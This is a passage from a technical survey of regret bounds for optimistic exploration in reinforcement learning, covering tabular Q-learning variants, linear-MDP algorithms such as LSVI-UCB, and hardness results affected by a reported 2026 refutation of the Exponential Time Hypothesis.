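| UCRL2 | Jaksch and colleagues | S√(H³AT) | No |
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | Azar and colleagues | √(H³SAT) | No |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | Azar and colleagues | H√(SAT) | Up to logarithms, from K ≈ S³AH³ |
| Modified MVP | Zhang and colleagues | H√(SAT) | Up to logarithms, for every K |
| MORE-UCBVI | Zamir and colleagues | H√(SAT) | Up to a constant, for large K |

No algorithm yet combines the last two rows by avoiding both the burn-in and the logarithm. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MVP is still the only online algorithm proven to achieve minimax-optimal regret without a burn-in, and nobody knows whether UCBVI actually has a burn-in or whether it is an artefact of the proofs. Among the standard kinds of MDP, minimax-optimal regret without a burn-in has been proven only for episodic MDPs with step-dependent transitions.

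All these results assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution or function. If an adversary can choose new losses in every episode, and the agent knows neither the losses nor the transitions, the best achievable regret is still of order √(H³SAK) up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) gave the first algorithm to reach it. The algorithm uses follow-the-regularized-leader, which chooses the policy that minimizes total past loss plus a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. Earlier algorithms of this type divided each observed loss by an optimistic estimate of how often the agent visits that state, and Li and Tsuchiya had to drop this step to remove the last extra factor of √S.

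## Model-free optimism: Q-learning with exploration bonuses

UCBVI stores an estimated probability for every combination of step, state, action and next state, which can take S²AH numbers. A table of Q-values has only SAH entries. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode, the model can take up to 200 million numbers, while the table takes 200,000. A model-free algorithm learns the Q-values directly and never builds the model.

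In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) call an algorithm model-free if its memory always grows more slowly than the space needed to store the MDP. That space is S²A in their setting, where transition probabilities are the same at every step. The word "always" is needed because early in a run, even an agent that stores every transition it has seen uses little memory. They concede that the definition is somewhat unintuitive, but it is hard to say exactly what else separates model-free from model-based algorithms.

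Researchers had good reason to doubt that model-free algorithms could explore efficiently. In 2006, every algorithm with a polynomial guarantee built a model and solved it. The best of these guarantees required experience of order S²A, roughly the number of bits needed to describe an MDP to a fixed precision, while the known lower bound was of order SA. Nobody knew whether an agent had to learn the dynamics to act well.

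The standard model-free method, Watkins's Q-learning from 1989, also passes information back slowly. It changes one value estimate per step, using the current estimate for the next state, so a discovery at the last step needs at least H − 1 further episodes to affect estimates at the first step. UCBVI, by contrast, recomputes all its values before each episode. Practitioners usually combined Q-learning with ε-greedy choice, which fails on long chains.

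### Delayed Q-learning

Strehl and colleagues showed that a model is unnecessary. Their agent acts in one run without restarts, and a reward i steps in the future counts γ^i as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The agent initially sets every action's Q-value to this maximum and always takes the action with the highest Q-value. It needs no separate exploration rule, because an untried action keeps its high starting value.

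A Q-value can change only after m visits to the state-action pair. The agent then averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state over those visits. If the average is at least 2ε₁ below the current Q-value, where ε₁ is a small tolerance, the agent replaces the Q-value with the average plus ε₁. Otherwise it keeps the old value. Averaging removes most of the noise and the added ε₁ offsets the rest, so with high probability no Q-value ever falls below the true one.

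Every successful update lowers a Q-value by at least ε₁, so each entry can change at most 1/((1 − γ)ε₁) times. If an attempt fails and no other entry has changed in the meantime, the agent stops collecting data for that pair until another entry changes. This limits the number of failed attempts too. With γ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.1, an entry changes at most 100 times. If there are also 10 states, 4 actions and a failure probability of 5%, the formula for m gives about 80,000 visits before each attempt.

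The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but about SA / ((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴) steps, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is linear in S, so learning to act well can take less experience than learning the dynamics. Its dependence on ε is much worse, growing as 1/ε⁴. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) convert the guarantee into a regret of order T^(4/5), leaving out S, A and H. For a million steps, T^(4/5) is about 63,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

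### Q-learning with an upper confidence bound

Jin and colleagues achieved the √T rate with a small change to ordinary Q-learning. They returned to episodes of H steps, with transition probabilities that may differ between steps. Every Q-value starts at H and every visit count at zero. At step h, in state s, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the action a with the highest Q_h(s, a), and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
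2. It adds one to the visit count of (s, a) at step h. Call the new count t.
3. It computes the bonus b_t = c·√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι = ln(SAT/p) for a failure probability p.
4. It sets Q_h(s, a) to (1 − α_t)·Q_h(s, a) + α_t·[r + V_{h+1}(s′) + b_t], with the learning rate α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t).
5. It sets V_h(s) to the highest Q-value in state s, or to H if that is smaller.

The learning rate is 1 on the first visit, so the first update completely replaces that entry's starting value. From then on, the bonuses keep the estimate optimistic.

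Suppose episodes have 4 steps and the agent takes an action for the 16th time in a given state at step 1. The action's Q-value is 3.8, and the only other action in that state has 3.75. The agent receives no reward and reaches a state with an estimated value of 1.4. The learning rate is 5/20 = 0.25. If c²ι is 1, which is smaller than the proof requires, the bonus is √(64/16) = 2. The update target is 0 + 1.4 + 2 = 3.4, and the Q-value becomes 0.75 × 3.8 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 3.7. No other Q-value changes, so the other action now has the higher value, and the agent will take it the next time it visits this state at step 1.

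### The learning rate

A learning rate of 1/t would make the Q-value a plain average of all observations so far. UCBVI also averages over all the next states it has seen, but it evaluates them with its current value estimates. Q-learning does not store the next states, so each old observation still contains the value estimate from the time of the visit. The average would therefore include the early estimates, which are far too high.

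Suppose H = 10 and an action always leads to the same state. For the first 100 visits the estimated value of that state is 10, and for the next 100 it is 2, the correct value. The plain average after 200 visits is 6. With the rate (H + 1)/(H + t), the first 100 visits have a combined weight of less than 0.1%, and the average is about 2.01. Roughly, only the last 1/H of the visits counts. A rate such as 1/√t would reduce the weight of old visits even faster, but the average would then depend on so few visits that noise would dominate.

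Even at the chosen rate, forgetting makes the estimate noisier. The squared weights sum to at most 2H/t, so the weighted average can be as noisy as a plain average of t/(2H) observations. The bonus is therefore of order √(H³/t), while the simpler bonus in UCBVI is of order H/√t.

### How errors pass from step to step

The proof that the Q-values are optimistic is an induction from the last step backwards, as for UCBVI. For the regret, let D_h be the total over all episodes of the difference between the estimated value at step h and the value that the agent's policy really earns from there. Optimism implies that regret is at most D_1. Jin and colleagues prove that, up to random noise that averages out,

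D_h ≤ SAH + (1 + 1/H)·D_{h+1} + B_h,

where B_h is of the order of the sum of the bonuses at step h. The first term covers the first visit to each pair. The factor 1 + 1/H is due to the learning rate. When the agent overestimates the value of a next state, the error enters the Q-value at that visit and remains, with falling weight, at all later visits to the same pair. These weights sum to exactly 1 + 1/H. Over H steps the errors therefore grow by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e ≈ 2.72.

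With a learning rate of 1/t, the first observation has weight 1 after one visit, then 1/2, then 1/3. These weights add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 visits, and their sum grows without limit. Multiplying by a factor of this kind at every step makes the bound exponential in H, as in earlier analyses of Q-learning.

The bonuses at one step sum to about √(H³SAK), by the same counting argument as for bandits. Multiplying by H steps gives

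regret of order √(H⁴SAT) = H²√(SAT),

up to logarithms. This exceeds the lower bound, H√(SAT), by a factor of H. A bonus based on the observed variance of the next state's value removes √H of this, for the same reason as in UCBVI. The agent can keep a running estimate of the variance without extra memory of a higher order. The regret is then of order

√(H³SAT) + √(H⁹S³A³).

The second term doesn't grow with T but can be very large. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the first term overtakes it only after about 640 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The simpler bound lacks this term and, in the same example, improves on the trivial bound after about 80,000 episodes. Jin and colleagues could not say whether the large term is real or an artefact of the proof.

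Both versions also find a good policy faster than delayed Q-learning. If the starting state comes from a fixed distribution, a random choice among the agent's past policies is probably within ε of optimal after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for delayed Q-learning.

### Splitting the value into a reference and an advantage

The remaining factor of √H comes from using only the latest 1/H of the data. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, remove it by separating the part of the value estimate that changes from a part that does not. They write

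V = V^ref + (V − V^ref).

The agent fixes the reference V^ref once it is a fairly accurate estimate. Old observations of V^ref therefore stay valid, and the agent can average over all of them. The advantage V − V^ref still changes, so the agent can use only recent observations of it, but these add little noise because the advantage is small.

Suppose H = 10, the agent has visited a state-action pair 10,000 times, and the advantage is never more than 1/H = 0.1. Without the split, the agent averages values of up to 10 over the last 1,000 visits, with an error of about 10/√1,000 ≈ 0.32. With the split, the error in the reference part is about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, and the error in the advantage part is about 0.1/√1,000 ≈ 0.003.

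The UCB-Advantage algorithm divides the visits to each state-action pair into stages. The first stage has H visits, and each later stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. The agent updates the Q-value only at the end of a stage. It computes one estimate by the ordinary rule and another by the split rule, each with its own bonus. The new Q-value is the smallest of these two estimates and the old Q-value. All three are optimistic, so the smallest is too. Once the agent has visited a state a set number of times at a given step, it saves its current value estimate as the reference value for that state and step.

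For large enough T, the regret is of order H√(SAT) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. In the comparison by Zamir and colleagues, the leading term has a logarithmic factor of √(ln K), smaller than UCBVI's ln K. The stages also limit the number of policy changes, counted separately for each state and step, to at most order SAH² ln T. This is useful when installing a new policy takes a lot of resources, for example when the agent controls hardware layout or database settings.

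### Settling the reference earlier

The optimal rate for UCB-Advantage holds only when T ≥ S⁶A⁴H²⁸, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, this is more than 10³⁷ episodes. One cause is that the agent fixes a state's reference value only after about SAH⁶ visits to that state, which is 80 million visits in this example.

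Li and colleagues let the agent decide from the data when the reference is good enough. Their algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, keeps pessimistic Q-values alongside the optimistic ones and updates them by subtracting the bonus. The true value lies between the two estimates, so once they differ by at most 1 in some state, the reference there is within 1 of the true value, and the agent stops updating it. The agent still chooses actions using the optimistic values and doesn't use the pessimistic ones directly.

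The advantage now stays below 2, which is larger than Zhang, Zhou and Ji allowed but still much smaller than H. The regret is of order H√(SAT) + H⁶SA, up to logarithms, and the optimal rate holds from T ≥ SAH¹⁰. This threshold is now linear in the number of states and actions, but the factor H¹⁰ is still large. In the example, the threshold is 80 billion episodes.

Another variant, UCB-M-Q, needs only SAH⁶ steps. It corrects old estimates with a momentum term and stores a separate value function for every state-action pair and step, which takes S²AH numbers. Zamir and colleagues list it as model-free with a lower memory requirement, but Li and colleagues say that this storage keeps it from being model-free, which is correct under the memory definition.

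Q-EarlySettled-Advantage changes its policy more often than UCB-Advantage, whose number of policy changes is logarithmic in T. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the number logarithmic again by updating in rounds, and the threshold is still SAH¹⁰.

### Bounds that depend on the gaps

Q-learning also has regret bounds that grow only like ln T but depend on the gaps Δ_h(s, a) in value between the best action and the others. The first, from 2021, applies to the simple bonus of Jin and colleagues and is of order H⁶SA·ln(SAT)/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest positive gap in the MDP. *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Q-Learning using Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (Zheng, Zhang and Xue, 2024) improves the main term by a factor of H for UCB-Advantage and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage. The improvement is larger when transitions are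 nearly deterministic, because these algorithms use variance estimates.

But a single small gap still determines the whole bound, as if every action were that hard to rule out. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, prove a bound that uses each action's own gap. The algorithm is still Q-learning with the simple bonus, and only the analysis is new. Expected regret is at most of order

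Σ H⁵·ln(SAT) / Δ_h(s, a) + Σ_h H³·(√Z_{h+1} + … + √Z_H)²·ln(SAT) / Δ_min,h + SAH³.

The first sum covers all inferior actions in all states and steps. Z_t is the number of optimal state-action pairs at step t, and Δ_min,h is the smallest positive gap at step h. The proof treats optimal and inferior actions separately, because the agent takes an inferior action only about ln T times but may take an optimal one in every episode.

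In the example with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, suppose each state has one best action and all other gaps are 0.5, except for a single gap of 0.01 at the first step. Without constants and the logarithm, the 2021 bound is 8 billion and the new one is about 300 million. The new bound still falls below the worst-case bound for the same algorithm only after roughly 4 trillion steps. Small gaps also add their full amount to the new bound even in states that a good policy never visits, which Dann and colleagues showed how to avoid in model-based algorithms.

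Any optimistic algorithm of this type must have regret of at least order S/Δ_min on some problems, in addition to the sum of 1/Δ_h(s, a) over the inferior actions. AMB, an algorithm from 2021, was meant to avoid the S/Δ_min term. It keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each action, discards actions that are certainly inferior, and takes the remaining action with the widest interval. Zhang, Zheng and Xue found that AMB cuts off its Q-values in a way that breaks the recursion in its proof, and that the proof applies a concentration inequality around the wrong mean. The regret bound for their corrected version has a 1/Δ_min term only for states with several optimal actions.

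They also ran the algorithms on random MDPs, the largest with 15 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, for 20 million episodes. The corrected version of AMB did better than the original, but plain optimistic Q-learning did best overall. The bonuses in these runs left out the logarithm that the proofs require. Random MDPs are also fairly easy to explore, since every action can lead to every state. Still, the results give little reason to prefer the algorithm with the better bound.

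Randomised exploration also achieves logarithmic regret. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) proves this for a version of Q-learning that samples its value estimates and does not take the gap as an input. The high powers of H in the tabular bounds may not be necessary. For linear MDPs, which the next section covers, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves an upper bound that grows as H³ and shows that no algorithm can improve on that power.

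### Comparison with UCBVI

Q-learning uses less memory than UCBVI by a factor of S, and it reduces computation by a larger factor. UCBVI needs about S²A operations per step to recompute its values, which is 10 million with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Q-learning only updates one entry in its table and finds the best action in one state.

| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Matches the lower bound, up to logarithms | Memory |
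|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, simple bonus | H²√(SAT) | No | SAH |
| Q-learning, variance bonus | √(H³SAT) | No | SAH |
| UCB-Advantage | H√(SAT) | From K ≈ S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | SAH |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | H√(SAT) | From K ≈ SAH⁹ | SAH |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | H√(SAT) | From K ≈ S³AH³ | S²AH |

In the long run, the best model-free algorithms match model-based ones in the rate of regret, but they take longer to reach that rate when episodes are long. By the thresholds in the table, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage reaches the optimal rate before UCBVI only if there are more than H³ states, or 1,000 for episodes of 10 steps. Li and colleagues use a higher threshold for UCBVI, which lowers the number of states required to H², or 100. The modified MVP algorithm, which is model-based, has no threshold to pass before it reaches the optimal rate. So a model-free method makes most sense when there are many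 states, short episodes and a lot of data.

An agent that has estimated transition probabilities can plan for a new reward function without starting again, provided it has explored the states that matter for that function. Regret bounds do not measure this advantage of learning a model. A table of Q-values applies to only one reward function. The VCG mechanism needs the best outcome for all n participants together and the best outcome with each of them left out, so a learner that keeps only Q-values would need a separate table for each of these n + 1 problems.

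## Large state spaces: optimism with linear and general function approximation

Even a table of Q-values is far too large for most markets. If each of 20 traders can hold between zero and four units of a good, the market has 5^20 states, or about 95 trillion. With 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the minimax lower bound on regret, √(H³SAK), stays above the trivial bound HK for the first HSA episodes, or nearly 4 quadrillion, ignoring constants. This lower bound applies to every algorithm that uses no information about how states resemble each other. The learner will never visit most states, so it has to infer their values from the states it does visit.

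Function approximation makes it possible to learn in large state spaces. The learner describes each pair of state and action by d numbers, called features, and assumes that values depend on the features in a simple way. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave the first algorithm for the linear case with polynomial running time and polynomial regret that doesn't need a simulator. Its regret bound doesn't depend on the number of states, S, or the number of actions, A.

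### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the learner knows a function φ that gives the feature vector of every state and action. There are also vectors θ_h and μ_h(s′), which the learner does not know, such that

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h and P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ_h(s′).

Here xᵀy means the sum of the products of the entries of x and y.

Suppose a planner's decision affects the next day only through the chance of high demand, and the planner knows how each decision changes that chance. Then the probabilities of high and low demand are the only two features needed. If the total reward from then on is 10 after high demand and 4 after low demand, an action with features (0.7, 0.3) has a Q-value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The planner only needs to learn 10 and 4, even if high demand can lead to trillions of states.

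In the general case, the expected value PV of any function V of the next state equals φᵀw, where w is the sum of μ_h(s′)V(s′) over all next states. By the Bellman equation, the Q-function of every policy is therefore linear in the features, with d unknown weights at each step. The learner doesn't need to estimate μ_h, which it could never do because μ_h has a separate vector for every state.

Every tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, so the linearity assumption only helps when far fewer features are enough. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) calls the assumption restrictive and cites a 2023 result by Lee and Oh that the required number of features can grow with the number of states.

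The features may also fit only approximately. If the rewards and transition probabilities are within ζ of linear, Jin and colleagues' bound gains a term of order ζdHT, which grows in proportion to T. With 10 features and 10 steps per episode, this term is about 100ζ per step, so the bound is uninformative unless ζ is well below 1%.

### LSVI-UCB: regression backwards in time

The algorithm is called LSVI-UCB, for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before each episode, it works backwards from step H to step 1, starting from V_{H+1} = 0. Let φ_τ, r_τ and s′_τ be the features, reward and next state that the agent observed at step h of an earlier episode τ. At each step, the agent computes:

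1. the matrix Λ_h = I + Σ_τ φ_τφ_τᵀ, where I is the identity matrix;
2. the weights w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ_τ[r_τ + V_{h+1}(s′_τ)];
3. the values Q_h(s, a) = min{H, φ(s, a)ᵀw_h + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s, a))} and V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a).

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value at every step of the episode. The second line is ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The agent never has to go through all states, because the regression only uses the values of states the agent has visited. Like UCBVI, the agent evaluates the next states in its past data with its current value estimates.

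The bonus is larger when the agent has less data in the direction of φ. In the tabular case, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is 1/(N + 1) after N visits, so the bonus is the usual β/√(N + 1). When actions share features, observing one also reduces the bonuses of the others.

In the example with high and low demand, suppose the agent has taken 99 actions, all with features (1, 0). Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The bonus is 0.1β for features (1, 0) but β for features (0, 1), about which the agent has learned nothing. For features (0.5, 0.5) it is about 0.50β, nearly all of it because the agent has no data on low demand.

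If the agent then takes one action with features (0.5, 0.5), the bonus for those features falls to 0.45β. The bonus for (0, 1) falls from β to 0.89β, even though the agent has never taken an action with those features, and the bonus for (1, 0) hardly changes. Λ depends on the features the agent has visited but not on the rewards, so the same kind of bonus can guide reward-free exploration.

### The elliptical potential lemma and the regret bound

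Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regression's prediction φᵀw_h differs from the target r_h + PV_{h+1} by at most the bonus. Optimism follows by the same backward induction as for UCBVI. Regret is then at most twice the sum of the bonuses, plus random noise of order H√T.

In a tabular MDP, the proof can add up the bonuses by counting visits to each state-action pair. In a linear MDP, the agent may never see the same features twice, so the proof uses the determinant of Λ instead. Let q_k = φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k be the squared bonus in episode k at some fixed step, without the factor β². Adding φ_kφ_kᵀ to Λ_k multiplies its determinant by 1 + q_k. In the example, q was 0.2525 for features (0.5, 0.5), so the determinant rose from 100 to 125.25.

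The determinant can't grow very fast. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so after K episodes no eigenvalue of Λ exceeds K + 1, and the determinant is at most (K + 1)^d. Since q_k is at most 1, it is also at most 2 ln(1 + q_k). Therefore

q_1 + … + q_K ≤ 2 ln det Λ_{K+1} ≤ 2d ln(K + 1).

This is the elliptical potential lemma. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots is at most √(2dK ln(K + 1)). With 10 features and a million episodes, this bound is about 17,000, or 0.017 per episode.

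The factor β has to be of order dH, up to logarithms. If V_{h+1} were a fixed function, √d·H would be enough. But the agent computes V_{h+1} from the same data as the regression, so the error bound has to hold for every value function that the algorithm might produce. Each of these functions depends on a weight vector and a d × d matrix, so there are d² numbers to allow for, and the square root of d² replaces √d. Multiplying β by the sum of √q over all H steps gives

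dH · H√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T),

up to logarithms. With 10 features and 10 steps, this improves on the trivial bound after about 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants, and the number of states makes no difference.

### Closing the gap in d

LSVI-UCB's bound exceeds the lower bound for linear MDPs, d√(H³K), by a factor of √(dH). He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, removed this factor with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++. Its regret is of order

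d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸,

up to logarithms, so it matches the lower bound when K is large.

Weighting each observation by the inverse of its estimated variance removes the factor of √H, as UCBVI's variance bonuses do. To remove √d, He and colleagues split V into V* and V − V*, as in the proof for UCBVI. Only V − V* then needs the allowance for all possible value functions, and it shrinks as the agent learns. The agent can't observe V*, so, like Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, it also keeps pessimistic values, whose distance from the optimistic values bounds V − V*.

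The weight on an observation must remain valid in all later episodes. He et al. ensure this by taking the minimum of the new and old optimistic estimates, so the values never rise. After many updates, however, the value function would be a minimum of many pieces, and the class of possible value functions would be too large. The agent therefore updates its values only when the determinant of Λ has doubled at some step, which happens at most about dH ln K times. This also makes the total running time proportional to K instead of K².

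Hu and colleagues (2022) announced the same rate earlier in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but their proof contained an error. They fixed the proof using He and colleagues' rule for infrequent updates.

LSVI-UCB++ has a better guarantee than LSVI-UCB only when the number of episodes is impractically large. With 10 features and 10 steps per episode, the d⁷H⁸ term in its bound is 10¹⁵, so the bound falls below that of LSVI-UCB only after about 10²³ episodes.

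*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* shows how much optimism itself may add to regret. When the smallest positive gap is Δ_min, LSVI-UCB++ has expected regret of order d²H³/Δ_min + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithms, compared with d³H⁵/Δ_min for LSVI-UCB. The paper also proves that any algorithm that keeps using an elliptical bonus throughout learning can have regret of order d²H³/Δ_min. The lower bound for algorithms in general is smaller by a factor of about d, and it's not clear whether a different kind of algorithm could achieve it. If one could, this would resemble the tabular setting, where Dann and colleagues found problems in which optimism increases regret by an avoidable factor of S.

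### Value-targeted regression and the eluder dimension

A learner may instead have several candidate models of how the market moves from one state to the next. In a linear mixture MDP, the true transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known base models P_1, …, P_d, with unknown weights. In 2020, Ayoub and colleagues proposed UCRL-VTR, an optimistic algorithm for this case that uses value-targeted regression (VTR).

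The agent uses each of the d base models to predict the expected value of the next state, P_iV_{h+1}, and regresses the observed value, V_{h+1}(s′), on these predictions. Suppose one model predicts 8, another predicts 4, and the observed values average 7. If the weights must sum to 1, their estimates are 0.75 and 0.25. The agent does not try to match the probability of every next state, so a model's errors about the next state matter only if they change the predicted value.

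The agent keeps all weights whose total squared error is close to the minimum and plans with the most favourable ones. It computes V_{h+1} before the episode in which it observes s′, so its regression, unlike LSVI-UCB's, does not need to allow for all possible value functions. The regret is of order d√(H³T). However, the agent has to average V over each base model's next states. As He and colleagues point out, this requires an integration or sampling routine, which can be computationally demanding or even intractable.

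The same procedure works for any family of models, not only weighted sums, but the analysis then needs a replacement for the elliptical potential lemma. Russo and Van Roy introduced one in 2013, the eluder dimension. Let F be a family of functions and ε a tolerance. An input x is independent of earlier inputs x_1, …, x_n if F contains two functions f and g with

Σ_i (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² ≤ ε² but |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

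In other words, two functions can agree on all the earlier inputs and still disagree on x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, at some common tolerance of at least ε. It limits how often an optimistic learner can make large prediction errors.

For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is d up to logarithmic factors. It can be much larger for families that look simple. One example is the family of functions on N points that are 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere, together with the function that is always 0. A learner that has seen zeros at some of the points still cannot rule out a 1 at any of the others, so the eluder dimension is N.

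In a bandit problem whose reward function belongs to a class F, an optimistic algorithm has regret of order √(dim · ln|F| · T) over T rounds, where dim is the eluder dimension of F and |F| is the number of functions in F, or of representative functions if F is infinite. For linear functions in d dimensions, dim and ln|F| are both about d, so the regret is about d√T. Two market algorithms in later sections, one for matching and one for exchange economies, rely on these tools.

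### ELEANOR and the limits of computation

Two years before LSVI-UCB++, an algorithm called ELEANOR achieved the same regret rate, of order dH√T. It also covers a larger class of problems, in which one Bellman update turns a linear function into an approximately linear one. LSVI-UCB adds a bonus at each step, so its value functions are no longer linear. ELEANOR instead chooses the weights at all steps jointly, to make the value of the starting state as large as the data allow. Its Q-functions stay linear, which removes the extra factor of √d in LSVI-UCB's regret bound. But Neu and Pike-Burke note that choosing the weights this way requires solving a complex optimisation problem in every episode, and He and colleagues describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient.

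| Algorithm | Setting | Leading term of regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | Linear MDP | √(d³H³T) | Polynomial |
| LSVI-UCB++ | Linear MDP | dH√T | Polynomial |
| UCRL-VTR | Linear mixture MDP | d√(H³T) | Depends on the base models |
| ELEANOR | Low Bellman error | dH√T | Intractable in general |

With weaker assumptions, efficient computation may be impossible. When only the optimal values V* and Q* are linear in the features, and not the transition probabilities, some algorithms need only a polynomial amount of data. However, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can find a good policy in polynomial time in this setting unless NP = RP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly. Most computer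 scientists believe the two classes differ.

The proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into an MDP. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms. A state of the MDP is an assignment. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates and chooses which of its three variables to flip. If the puzzle has a solution, at least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to it. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. Running out of time earns a reward with probability so small that a polynomial-time learner will almost certainly never see it.

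The optimal values in this MDP are low-degree polynomials in the variables, so they are linear in features that are products of a few variables. A learner that finds a good policy has therefore solved the puzzle. The difficulty depends on noisy rewards. When transitions and rewards are deterministic, an algorithm from 2013 solves the problem in time of order dH.

Other hardness results relied on assumptions stronger than NP ≠ RP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n, and its randomised version extends this to randomised algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic subexponential-time algorithm, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. A deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised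 one, so the randomised version is false too.

Several results in reinforcement learning are therefore no longer supported. Kane and colleagues' 2022 paper also gave a stronger result, a specific superpolynomial lower bound on running time, which assumed the randomised hypothesis. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) assumed it too, in its main theorems, which put the necessary time at roughly exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)).

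The same is true of a theorem in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) that rules out efficient algorithms for aligning a simple kind of language-model policy with feedback. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) also uses the randomised hypothesis, so any bound there that depends on it is unsupported too.

These bounds may still be true, since a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself give a faster algorithm for reinforcement learning. For linear V* and Q*, it still holds that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP. The upper bound in the 2023 paper, from an algorithm that takes time exponential in about min(d, √H), also still holds. Where the best possible running time lies between these two bounds is again an open question.

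The refutation has no practical effect yet. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Optimism without explicit bonuses

An elliptical bonus needs a fixed list of features and the inverse of a d × d matrix. A neural network that learns its own features has neither a fixed φ nor an obvious Λ. In *Regularization in the Face of Uncertainty* (Chi, 2025), a talk on exploration with large models, Chi says that upper confidence bounds perform poorly with complex function approximation, and proposes building the optimism into the fitting of the model. The learner chooses the f that minimises

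L(f) − α·V*(f),

where L(f) measures how badly f fits the data, V*(f) is the highest value that any policy could achieve if f were true, and α is a positive constant. This is called value-incentivised exploration, and the idea goes back to work on adaptive control by Kumar and Lin in 1982.

A bandit example shows why this leads to exploration. Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.6 after 100 pulls and arm B has 0.5 after one pull. L is the total squared error and α is 0.5. Raising the estimate for A increases L quickly because it contradicts 100 observations, so the best increase is only 0.0025. Raising the estimate for B contradicts only one observation, so the best estimate is 0.75. The learner pulls B because raising its estimate gives the lower objective. For squared error, the rule is equivalent to adding a bonus of α/(4N) to the average of an arm with N pulls, but the learner never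 has to compute the bonus.

In general, computing V*(f) requires maximising over policies inside the minimisation over f, which can be as hard as ELEANOR's problem. Chi avoids this for language models that learn from human comparisons of two answers. The usual objective penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. This penalty gives a formula that links each reward function to its best policy, so the developer can train the language model directly on a single loss.

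Chi reports regret of order √T for this method, up to logarithmic factors, if the true and estimated rewards are bounded. In a small experiment on summarising text, the method won about 45% of direct comparisons with the same method without the value term and lost about 41%, a small advantage. Chi calls the experiments "toy". Reversing the sign of α makes the method pessimistic.

Pavlovic and colleagues also learn from comparisons, but in a full MDP. In each episode, the learner runs two policies from the same state and only finds out which run a person preferred. The probability of each answer depends on the difference in total reward. The learner can't compute a bonus for the whole run in advance because it doesn't yet know which states it will visit, so the algorithm adds random noise to its value estimates instead.

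In place of d features, Pavlovic and colleagues use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are and can stand for infinitely many features. The regret is of order

K^(1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1))),

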